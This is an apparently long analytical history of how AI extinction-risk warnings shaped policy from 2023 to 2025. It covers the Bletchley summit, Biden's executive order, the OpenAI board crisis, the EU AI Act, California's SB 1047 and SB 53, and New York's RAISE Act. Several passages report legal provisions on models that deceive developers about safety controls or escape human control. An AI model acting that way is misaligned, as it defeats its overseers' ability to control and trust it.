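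The pause letter made a specific request for a mixture of reasons, and many people who signed it did not want a pause. The extinction statement gave a single reason for concern and requested no particular action, so Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign it while their companies went on training larger models. It also gave sympathetic ministers nothing to enact. In Kingdon's terms, it could raise the problem but offered no solution to attach to it.

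The statement did fairly well by the center's own aim. Heaven wrote two weeks later that once-extreme views had become mainstream talking points with the attention of world leaders. Jenna Burrell, research director at Data & Society and a critic of the warnings, said the voices behind them had become "too loud to be ignored". LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the fears "preposterously ridiculous", and others objected that they drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the downsides seriously and start managing them.

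Newspapers and broadcasters were less precise in the explanations they added. Nerlich cites a BBC summary of the center's worries that listed AI-designed chemical weapons, misinformation, surveillance by a powerful few, and people becoming dependent on machines as in the film *Wall-E*. Several of these would be terrible but would not kill everyone. The astronomer Martin Rees told *The Independent* on 4 June that AI was a threat on the scale of a pandemic but would not mean the death of humanity.

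### What governments were doing

The order of events settles some questions about cause.

| Date in 2023 | Warnings | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Press reports the pause letter; Yudkowsky's article appears | UK publishes a white paper that leaves AI to existing regulators |
| 24 April | | UK announces £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models |
| 1 May | Hinton's interview | |
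| 4 May | | White House meets heads of AI companies |
| 16 May | | US Senate hearing with Altman |
| 24 May | | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets Altman, Hassabis and Amodei |
| 30 May | Extinction statement | |
| 7 June | | UK announces an international summit |
| 25 July | | US Senate hearing with Bengio, Russell and Amodei |
| 30 October | | US executive order |
| 1–2 November | | Summit at Bletchley Park |

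The Senate hearing of 16 May took place two weeks before the extinction statement, so the statement can't have caused it. The pause letter and Hinton's interview could have contributed, but the hearing was mostly about issues other than extinction. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened it with a recording in which a clone of his voice read remarks written by ChatGPT. The remarks, which appear in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), were about the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and inequality. The law firm Akin Gump (2023), in a summary for clients, listed the senators' main concerns as intellectual property, disinformation, privacy and jobs. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, emphasised elections and whether companies would be liable for harm.

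In one exchange, the subject easily shifted from extinction to jobs. Blumenthal quoted an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman responded by talking about jobs. The policy ideas were still fairly ambitious. Witnesses proposed licences and transparency rules for AI companies, and senators discussed a new federal agency.

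The warnings had a more visible influence on who testified. The subcommittee's next AI hearing, on 25 July, was the full Judiciary Committee's fifth on the subject that year, according to Crowell's *The Future is Here* (2023). The three witnesses, whom Hendrix names in a second transcript, were Bengio, Russell and Amodei, all of whom had signed the extinction statement. Blumenthal said at the hearing that the future was "not science fiction or fantasy". Congress would have held hearings on AI after ChatGPT anyway, but it probably would not have chosen such a panel without the events of the spring. It passed no general AI law that year.

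### Britain's summit and institute

The change was sharpest in Britain. On the day the pause letter appeared in the news, the British government published a white paper subtitled "a pro-innovation approach", in which it planned no new regulator or immediate legislation. In April it funded a taskforce to build up British capability in foundation models as well as make them safe. Ten weeks after the white paper, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.

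The press linked the summit to the warnings. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced it, barely a week after the extinction statement, and lawmakers as only starting to think about chatbots. Nerlich's search of British newspapers ends on 8 June with a headline in *The Times* about a "Sunak summit to rein in 'existential' AI risk". The same week, newspapers reported that an adviser to Sunak had said AI could be powerful enough to kill many people within two years.

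Still, a week is very little time to plan a summit, and Sunak had been discussing the subject before the statement came out. The phrase "existential threats" had already appeared in the government's account of the meeting with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May. Sunak had other reasons to want a summit, since it would make Britain look like a leader in technology and give him something to offer on a trip to Washington. It seems likely that the warnings as a group moved the government from promoting AI towards worrying about it, and that the statement then provided the occasion for the summit and much of the language.

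People who took extinction risk seriously were also available when the government needed advice. *Byline Times* (2023) reported that the taskforce included Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and a supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The research centre he had founded was also one of the technical organisations working with the government on the summit. *Byline Times* saw this as a conflict of interest. Christiano's involvement also fits Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs.

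By October Sunak was pressing other countries to agree that AI could cause "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*). He mostly succeeded. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration also covered bias and privacy, but did not mention extinction.

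Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but much of the coverage again went to a celebrity, Elon Musk. GZERO's *OK, Doomer* (2023) called Sunak's interview with Musk the biggest draw.

The more solid result was the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the April taskforce and which Sunak launched at the summit. Its staff would test new models for dangerous abilities, and leading companies agreed in principle to let governments do this before release. The money and the organisation therefore predate Hinton's interview and the extinction statement, but not ChatGPT or the pause letter. The organisation's purpose changed over the summer, from building a national capability to checking whether other people's systems were safe.

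### The American executive order

President Biden signed the executive order on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It defined the models concerned to include systems that might escape human control through deception, which is close to what advocates fear. Most of the order dealt with other subjects, such as fraud, discrimination, privacy, workers and visas for skilled immigrants.

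The pause letter had also asked for tracking of large-scale computing and for watermarks, on which the order commissioned guidance. This overlap is weak evidence that the letter influenced the order, because both ideas were already circulating among AI policy specialists. The administration's later steps were consistent with the federal process that Jean-Pierre described in March. It met with companies in May, obtained voluntary safety commitments from them in July, and issued the order in October. Because it had published a blueprint before ChatGPT, it would very probably have issued some kind of order without the letters.

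The section on powerful models is harder to explain that way, and specialists may have influenced it more than headlines did. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* says that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with long-standing ties to the US military, heavily shaped the order. RAND had accepted money from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that gave the most to work on extinction risk. Open Philanthropy was also paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article is hostile to this network and treats its funding as evidence of capture. RAND would have had access to the White House without the grant, though, and a reporting rule for very large models is useful for ordinary national security. But if the account is roughly right, the advocates' most specific gain in the United States owed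 more to experts who had drafts ready than to public alarm, which at most made officials readier to listen.

The EU had been discussing rules for foundation models since before ChatGPT, so the statement mainly influenced speeches there. Kayser-Bril (2026) points out in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's words in September 2023. Commission documents from 2021 had not listed societal collapse among AI's risks. Kayser-Bril adds that von der Leyen praised the companies' voluntary commitments a few seconds later, so the new language did not lead her to demand stricter rules on that occasion.

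### What survived

The pause never happened. Kayser-Bril writes that none of the executives who signed the letter kept to it, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023, less than four months after signing. Kayser-Bril suspects that the executives never wanted a moratorium and were trying to shift attention away from the regulation of existing products. Musk's conduct is consistent with that. The academics whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had never expected a pause and signed to make a point. Reiner thought companies had probably slowed down a little, but admitted that nobody could know.

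Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. This also ended the reporting requirement for large models. An executive order needs only a president's signature, so Biden could act quickly while Congress was still holding hearings, and a successor could undo the order in a day.

The institutes proved more durable, as Downs would have predicted of agencies founded during a period of alarm. The American one, which the Commerce Department had set up after the order, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Britain's, which the Labour government had inherited, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It kept its staff and its work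 on testing the most advanced models, including research on whether people can control them.

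## The OpenAI board crisis, November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, fifteen days after he attended the Bletchley Park summit. Four days later the company agreed to take him back. Many journalists explained the dismissal as an attempt to slow down a dangerous technology, so the crisis brought the dispute over extinction risk much publicity that advocates had not sought. It also came in the last month of negotiations over the EU's AI Act, when lawmakers were arguing about whether companies like OpenAI could regulate themselves.

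### From dismissal to return

OpenAI was unusual in that a non-profit board controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. The independent directors held no shares in the business, and their job was to make sure that AGI benefited humanity, even if investors lost money as a result.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Greg Brockman, the sixth director, lost his position as chairman and quit the company. Altman's removal surprised Microsoft, which had agreed to invest $13 billion.

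CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) describes the aftermath of Altman's dismissal. Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new research unit. More than 700 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Sutskever also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. OpenAI had two interim chief executives in the meantime, and the second lasted less than 72 hours.

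On 21 November the company agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and the new directors agreed to an investigation.

### What the coverage was about

The crisis brought the largest burst of American cable news coverage of OpenAI or Altman in about a year, according to The GDELT Project's *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year*, which draws on a database of news broadcasts. *Tracking the Fallout of OpenAI's Leadership Shakeup* (Brown, 2023), written for a public relations firm, reported on 30 November that the intense media focus had largely died down. The GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024) reported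 that OpenAI had mostly faded from television news by the following April.

These counts cover mentions of OpenAI and its chief executive, so they don't measure how many viewers heard about extinction. Over the whole year, business channels covered OpenAI more than general news channels did, although Fox Business mentioned it about as often as CNN. This fits the idea that television treated OpenAI mainly as a business story, but it is weak evidence about the week of the crisis.

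Safety came up in coverage of Altman's dismissal almost at once. The board said only that he was "not consistently candid" with it, without giving examples, so reporters turned to anonymous sources. By the evening of the dismissal, the technology news site The Information had reported in a briefing that OpenAI's leaders had been split over AI safety. The same night, the journalist Kara Swisher reported in a post that people who wanted more caution had clashed with Altman over profit and the speed of development. Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?* reproduces her post.

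Reuters then reported on a research project called Q*, which could apparently do basic mathematics without outside help. Some observers saw this as a step towards AGI, and the report suggested that the project might have contributed to Altman's dismissal. Several sources soon cast doubt on this, as CJR noted. Other reports focused on a quarrel between Altman and Toner. Toner had co-written an academic paper that Altman reportedly thought too critical of OpenAI and too kind to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. Altman allegedly tried to remove Toner from the board.

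Much of the coverage mentioned the danger of advanced AI, but mostly as the directors' possible motive. Readers learned that some directors might have feared for humanity, then followed a contest over who would run a valuable company. The directors did not publicly argue that the danger was real, so journalists had little to report about it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalled that many people saw the coverage as a story about one company's internal affairs, with little bearing on society. This is one business editor's impression almost three years later, but it seems right.

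### How effective altruism got the blame

The backgrounds of two directors gave journalists a simpler explanation. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* pointed out that Toner and McCauley had both worked in the effective altruism movement. Many effective altruists considered extinction risk from AI one of the world's most important problems. The movement already had a poor reputation. Its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, and a jury had convicted him of fraud two weeks before Altman's dismissal.

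On 20 November, Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared OpenAI with FTX, each of which had a founder named Sam and fell into turmoil in November. Two days later, the *Wall Street Journal* published McMillan and Seetharaman (2023), *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley—and Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI*, whose subheading presented Altman's dismissal as a sign of effective altruism's influence and his return as a sign of its limits.

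Some articles were much harsher. The Daily Beast blamed AI doomerism for the firing in its headline, *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*. Orlowski's *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism* (2023), published by the British website Spiked, called effective altruism a "mad, apocalyptic ideology" and claimed that its followers made up the board. The news site Semafor, quoted in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, wrote that effective altruists seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms".

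Semafor counted three of the six directors as having deep ties to effective altruism, whereas Platformer named only Toner and McCauley. Three directors could not have outvoted the other three, and Toner and McCauley needed both Sutskever and D'Angelo to form a majority. D'Angelo also kept a seat after Altman's return, which would be odd if the new board was meant to exclude the people responsible for the firing.

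The charge had some basis. According to the employees' letter, the board had told OpenAI's managers that allowing the company to be destroyed would be "consistent with the mission". An ordinary corporate board would be unlikely to say this, so if the directors did, it suggests that they took their duty to humanity literally. Semafor's complaint about competence was also partly justified, since the directors had apparently not foreseen that the staff would revolt. But none of this shows that they dismissed Altman to slow AI down.

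### The board's reasons and the law firm's review

In its announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the board said that Altman's lack of candour had hindered its ability to carry out its responsibilities. The announcement restated OpenAI's mission but did not mention a dangerous model, a disagreement about speed or a risk to humanity.

In December the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, they attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown in trust between him and the old board. They ruled out worries about unsafe or insecure products, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances, and what it had told investors, customers and partners. They also accepted that the original announcement had described the old board's reasons accurately.

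The review was more critical of how the directors had acted. They had moved quickly, without warning important people, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale concluded that they had the power to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The company published only this summary, not the full report (OODA Loop, 2024). The directors who commissioned the review had an interest in its outcome because they were already working with Altman. Toner and McCauley were plainly unhappy with how things had ended. They said in a joint statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (quoted in Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman*, 2024).

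The two sides mostly agreed on why the board fired Altman. In May 2024 Toner denied that a technological advance had frightened the board and blamed years of dishonesty, including important decisions that Altman had not shared in advance, according to Fortune (2024). Toner had good reason to claim a nobler motive if there had been one. Testimony in Elon Musk's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI was similar. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and that the process began when Sutskever confided some concerns, Newsday reported. Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer who briefly replaced Altman, testified that he habitually told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former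 technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Safety concerns might have mattered indirectly, because a board that thinks its company could build something dangerous has more reason to worry about a chief executive who withholds information. This is a weaker claim than the one in the headlines, that the directors panicked about a discovery or were trying to stop AI.

### The last weeks of the AI Act negotiations

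The EU dispute over foundation models was already a week old when the board dismissed Altman. The European Parliament had added binding duties for these models to its draft of the AI Act after ChatGPT's release. On 10 November, talks between Parliament and the member states broke down because Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter regulation of the models, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). The three countries wanted companies to follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. Fortune (2023) described protecting European start-ups, such as France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, as a key sticking point.

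Details of the three governments' position reached the press during the weekend of the crisis, including in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). The timing was awkward for them because OpenAI's board, whose purpose was to put humanity ahead of profit, had just lost a dispute with the company's staff and its largest investor.

Supporters of binding rules used the crisis to argue their case. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, said it showed that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman's ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023). Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, pointed to the lack of transparency and the dependence on a few influential companies. Gary Marcus, an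 AI expert at New York University, asked lawmakers not to "gut" the Act. Even Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to organisations working on extinction risk, told Semafor that the world should not rely on this sort of voluntary governance.

These people held their positions before Altman's ouster. Parliament's negotiators had walked out of the 10 November meeting over foundation models, and Marcus was defending rules that were already on the table. Silicon UK's *Sam Altman Ouster Adds Fuel To EU AI Regulation Debate* reported a renewed sense of urgency, but at their next meeting on 27 November, six days after Altman's return, the negotiators made no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

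Spain, which then chaired the Council of member states' governments, had earlier proposed stricter rules for the most powerful models, but at the 27 November meeting it said it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. The member states' formal position was therefore weaker after the crisis than Spain's original proposal. Table.Media reported that when the states' ambassadors met on 1 December, France still opposed tough regulation, while other countries were somewhat more flexible.

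Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act late on 8 December, after a final round that began two days earlier. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes the final Act as having a separate track for general-purpose AI and a further category for models that pose systemic risk. This is fairly close to the tiered approach that France, Germany and Italy had opposed. On 10 December, the law scholar Philipp Hacker welcomed the agreement as extremely important but criticised parts of it, including its treatment of foundation models (Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*).

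The three governments may have given way partly because the crisis made it embarrassing to keep defending self-regulation. Other pressures were stronger. Parliament had refused to drop the subject, and everyone wanted to finish before the 2024 European elections. The compromise had also been available before Altman's dismissal. Supporters of binding rules used the crisis as an argument, but no government publicly cited it as a reason to change position, so its effect was probably small and most likely towards stricter rules.

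Extinction risk was a minor part of the argument even then. Parliament wanted the most powerful models to meet binding requirements on cybersecurity, testing and environmental impact. Amnesty International accused the three governments of endangering human rights protections, while industry groups complained about unclear definitions and copyright rules. Benifei and van Huffelen drew a lesson from OpenAI about trusting companies, and it would have applied equally to a company in another industry.

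### Advocates' standing afterwards

Toner and Sutskever, who had both favoured caution, immediately lost their seats on OpenAI's board, and CJR concluded that supporters of faster development appeared to have won. It quoted the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who thought that an attempt to slow AI down would instead accelerate it. Evans accepted the popular account of the directors' motives, but his prediction did not depend on that account being true, because anyone who believed it had just seen directors lose their seats after trying to stop a leading AI company.

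Damage is harder to find in Washington. Some researchers there resented the effective altruists, and *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes one who called their arrival "an epic infiltration". Others complained that the movement's wealthy backers were distracting officials from bias, privacy and copyright. Both groups were objecting to too much influence. In April 2024, five months after the crisis, the Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher who had advised the British taskforce, as head of AI safety at the new American institute. A connection with effective altruism was evidently not disqualifying. Some officials may have become warier in private, but the appointment suggests that technical expertise still mattered more than the headlines.

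The press remembered the quarrel longer than the board's actual complaint. Early articles had linked concern about extinction with a cult, a fraud and a failed coup, and "doomer" was by then a convenient label for all of them. Later campaigns against advocates also used the label. WilmerHale's findings came out almost four months after the crisis, when OpenAI no longer dominated the news. They should have cleared effective altruism of the main charge, but WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct had not required dismissal, which did little to vindicate Toner and McCauley.

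Not all later coverage was hostile. Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike wrote in a post that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg reports that the post had 6.1 million views. Leike's complaint was much closer to journalists' explanation for Altman's dismissal than anything the board had said at the time.

People arguing for regulation have also continued to draw on the crisis. Verfassungsblog (2026) cited OpenAI's history as evidence that voluntary commitments are fragile under commercial pressure. It added that the AI Act would not solve the problem, because the Act mainly regulates products, while companies decide internally how much risk to take and when to slow down. By that reasoning, even the strictest rules under consideration in December 2023 would have left OpenAI's next board with much the same difficulty.

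## State and federal AI bills between the peaks, 2024–2025

In the two years after the OpenAI crisis, American lawmakers made four decisions relevant to extinction risk while the subject was mostly out of the headlines. California's legislature passed a strict AI safety bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In July 2025 the US Senate refused to stop states from regulating AI. California and New York then each enacted a milder safety law by the end of the year. Frightening news can explain little of the timing of these decisions, so they are a useful comparison with 2023.

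### SB 1047

California's effort began in September 2023, less than four months after the extinction statement, when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline bill. It would have required AI companies to test their most advanced models and disclose their safety plans to the state, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. The full bill, SB 1047, followed on 7 February 2024.

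The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, describes a demanding early version of the bill. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order, and others of similar ability. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability". A model had such a capability if it could make it much easier to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A model that could do that much damage by acting on its own, in ways that would be criminal for a person, also counted.

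A developer that could not rule this out would need a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. It would not be allowed to train or release the model while an unreasonable risk remained. A new state division would oversee these requirements, and fines could reach 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, or 30 per cent for later violations.

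None of these harms amounts to extinction, but the warnings of 2023 clearly shaped the bill. One of its three co-sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group behind the extinction statement. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that Hinton and Bengio backed the bill. The bill's text, quoted by KQED, warned about future AI "if not properly subject to human controls". Wiener also drew heavily on Biden's 2023 order, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. That order gave him a ready-made definition of a dangerous model.

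The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. Wiener weakened it on 15 August after advice from industry, dropping the new division and the penalties for perjury. The Assembly then approved it by 48 to 16, and the Senate passed the amended version by 30 to 9 (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). Opposition had grown even though the bill was milder, probably because companies had started to take it seriously.

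There seems to be no count of articles about SB 1047 to compare with the peaks of 2023. Fortune (2024) wrote that the bill had captured national attention because of Silicon Valley's vocal pushback, so the news was mainly about the conflict, with the danger as background. Fortune described the bill as a response to cyberattacks and biological weapons. *From sci-fi to state law*, an article reposted on thenote.app that summer, was more sceptical. Its headline used a science-fiction frame, and it included critics who thought the bill had an "overblown focus on existential threats". Readers may have encountered extinction risk mostly through accusations that the bill's supporters were too focused on it.

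Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model and would apply strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them. EU lawmakers had already argued over whether to regulate models or their uses. Supporters of SB 1047 could reply that a model able to help build a weapon is dangerous whatever its intended use.

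The two objections conflict, since one implies that the bill covered too few models and the other that it burdened harmless ones. Senator Scott Wiener made a similar complaint in a statement, adding that companies now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Business groups welcomed the veto. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". The Los Angeles Times presented the veto as a win for the industry in its headline, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

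In his veto message, Newsom still agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for rules based on evidence. The same day, he announced that experts would help the state write them.

### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In June 2025 Republicans in the US Senate tried to use President Trump's tax and spending bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The version that the Senate Commerce Committee released on 5 June tied the ban to $500 million of new broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. A state that kept enforcing its AI laws would have risked losing federal funds.

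Microsoft and Meta had made the ban on state AI laws their top priority, and White House technology advisers supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). But state legislators from across the country, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, Inside Privacy reported. The governors mattered because their party controlled the Senate. Whatever they thought of AI, they objected to the ban because they believed states had a right to make their own laws.

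Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect state laws on privacy and children's safety online. The ban might have halted enforcement of Tennessee's rules on AI-generated deepfakes, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Blackburn first agreed with Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the compromise did nothing for children or consumers. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted her calling it "Section 230 on steroids", a reference to the law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits. The deal collapsed during an all-night session, and Blackburn and Cantwell together proposed removing the ban.

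On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates the opposition, because supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep the ban once the compromise had failed, and Cruz also voted to remove it. Still, the ban had too few reliable supporters to survive, even though the largest technology companies badly wanted it.

Extinction risk had almost no visible part in the debate over the moratorium or in the news coverage. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Ed Markey, another Democrat, talked about children, local communities and "Big Tech billionaires". Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) reported the vote as one episode in the passage of the tax bill, and Bloomberg Government reported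 it as a defeat for Silicon Valley.

The result was still very valuable to advocates, because a ten-year ban would probably have made two frontier safety bills unenforceable or very expensive to enforce. New York's legislature had passed one a few weeks earlier, and a California Assembly committee approved the other, Wiener's new bill, by 12 votes to 0 on the day of the Senate vote. Advocates got one of their most important results from a coalition that was mostly worried about something else.

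### SB 53

Wiener's second bill was at first largely a measure to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, which disappointed some supporters of SB 1047, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Many were waiting for Newsom's expert working group, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two others, which published its final report on 17 June 2025. The report recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, in which companies disclose their safety practices and others can check them. It also found that evidence of models contributing to weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the group's March draft.

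Wiener added the recommendations to the bill three weeks later. The dates below, except those of the report and the book, come from LegiScan's *CA SB53*, a record of the bill's progress.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 January | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 28 May | State Senate passes it, 37–0 |
| 17 June | Working group publishes its final report |
| 8 July | Wiener adds the disclosure and reporting rules |
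| 12 September | Assembly passes the expanded bill, 59–7 |
| 13 September | Senate agrees to the changes, 29–8 |
| 16 September | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the bestseller about extinction risk, appears |
| 23 September | The bill reaches the governor |
| 29 September | Newsom signs it |

Legislators had settled the text of SB 53 and held the final vote three days before the book was published, so the book could have influenced only Newsom's decision to sign. His decision can be explained without it. Newsom had asked for expert recommendations after the veto, and a California Legislature analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to put them into law in a form "much narrower than its predecessor". A second veto would have meant rejecting the results of a process he had started. The signing came soon after publication because California's session ends in mid-September and the governor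 then has about a month to act on the remaining bills.

SB 53 requires the largest AI companies, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed one requirement it called a world first. Companies must report when a model deceives its developers during testing about how well its safety controls are working, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. This resembles the scenario advocates describe, in which a capable system hides what it is doing.

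The law does not require safety tests or a way to shut models down, and creates no new liability for harm. "This is a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill," Wiener said at a hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript. Edwards (2025) wrote in *California's newly signed AI law* that the law gave large technology companies exactly what they wanted. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the approach on the grounds that disclosure is the right place to start when technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Both views are plausible, because public safety plans make it easier to notice when a company breaks its own rules, but a company can comply with the law even if those rules are rather weak.

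Press coverage of SB 53 mostly focused on who had won. Lima-Strong's *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (2025) described the end of a tumultuous year of negotiations and the possibility that Washington would override the law. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) promised both innovation and public trust, with little sense of alarm. In Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), one co-sponsor called the law the end of a multi-year campaign, which seems the best short explanation for its passage. Economic Security California Action and Encode, a youth-led group, had sponsored both of Wiener's bills, and the second time they had a report from experts whom the governor trusted.

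### New York's RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025, and the legislature passed it in June. New York's procedure gave Governor Kathy Hochul until the end of the year to act (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Meanwhile, technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Hochul proposed cutting it back. According to Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, Hochul agreed to sign the original bill, and lawmakers agreed to pass the changes in 2026.

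Hochul signed New York's AI safety bill on 19 December, eight days after Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted the contrast near the top and described New York and California as setting de facto national rules while Congress struggled to agree on any. Federal opposition made the signing more newsworthy, although its timing was due more to the end-of-year deadline.

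The changes brought New York's law close to California's. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, which must register with the state and publish a safety framework. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One listed way this could happen is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

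The laws of both states use the 10^26 threshold from Biden's revoked order. The early warnings seem to have influenced these laws mostly indirectly, through definitions and organisations that outlasted the coverage.

### Federal attempts to override the states

After the 99–1 vote, opponents of state AI laws tried other routes. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that by November 2025 Republican lawmakers were again seeking support for a ban. Trump's order of 11 December told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds. According to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI rules than any other state since 2016.

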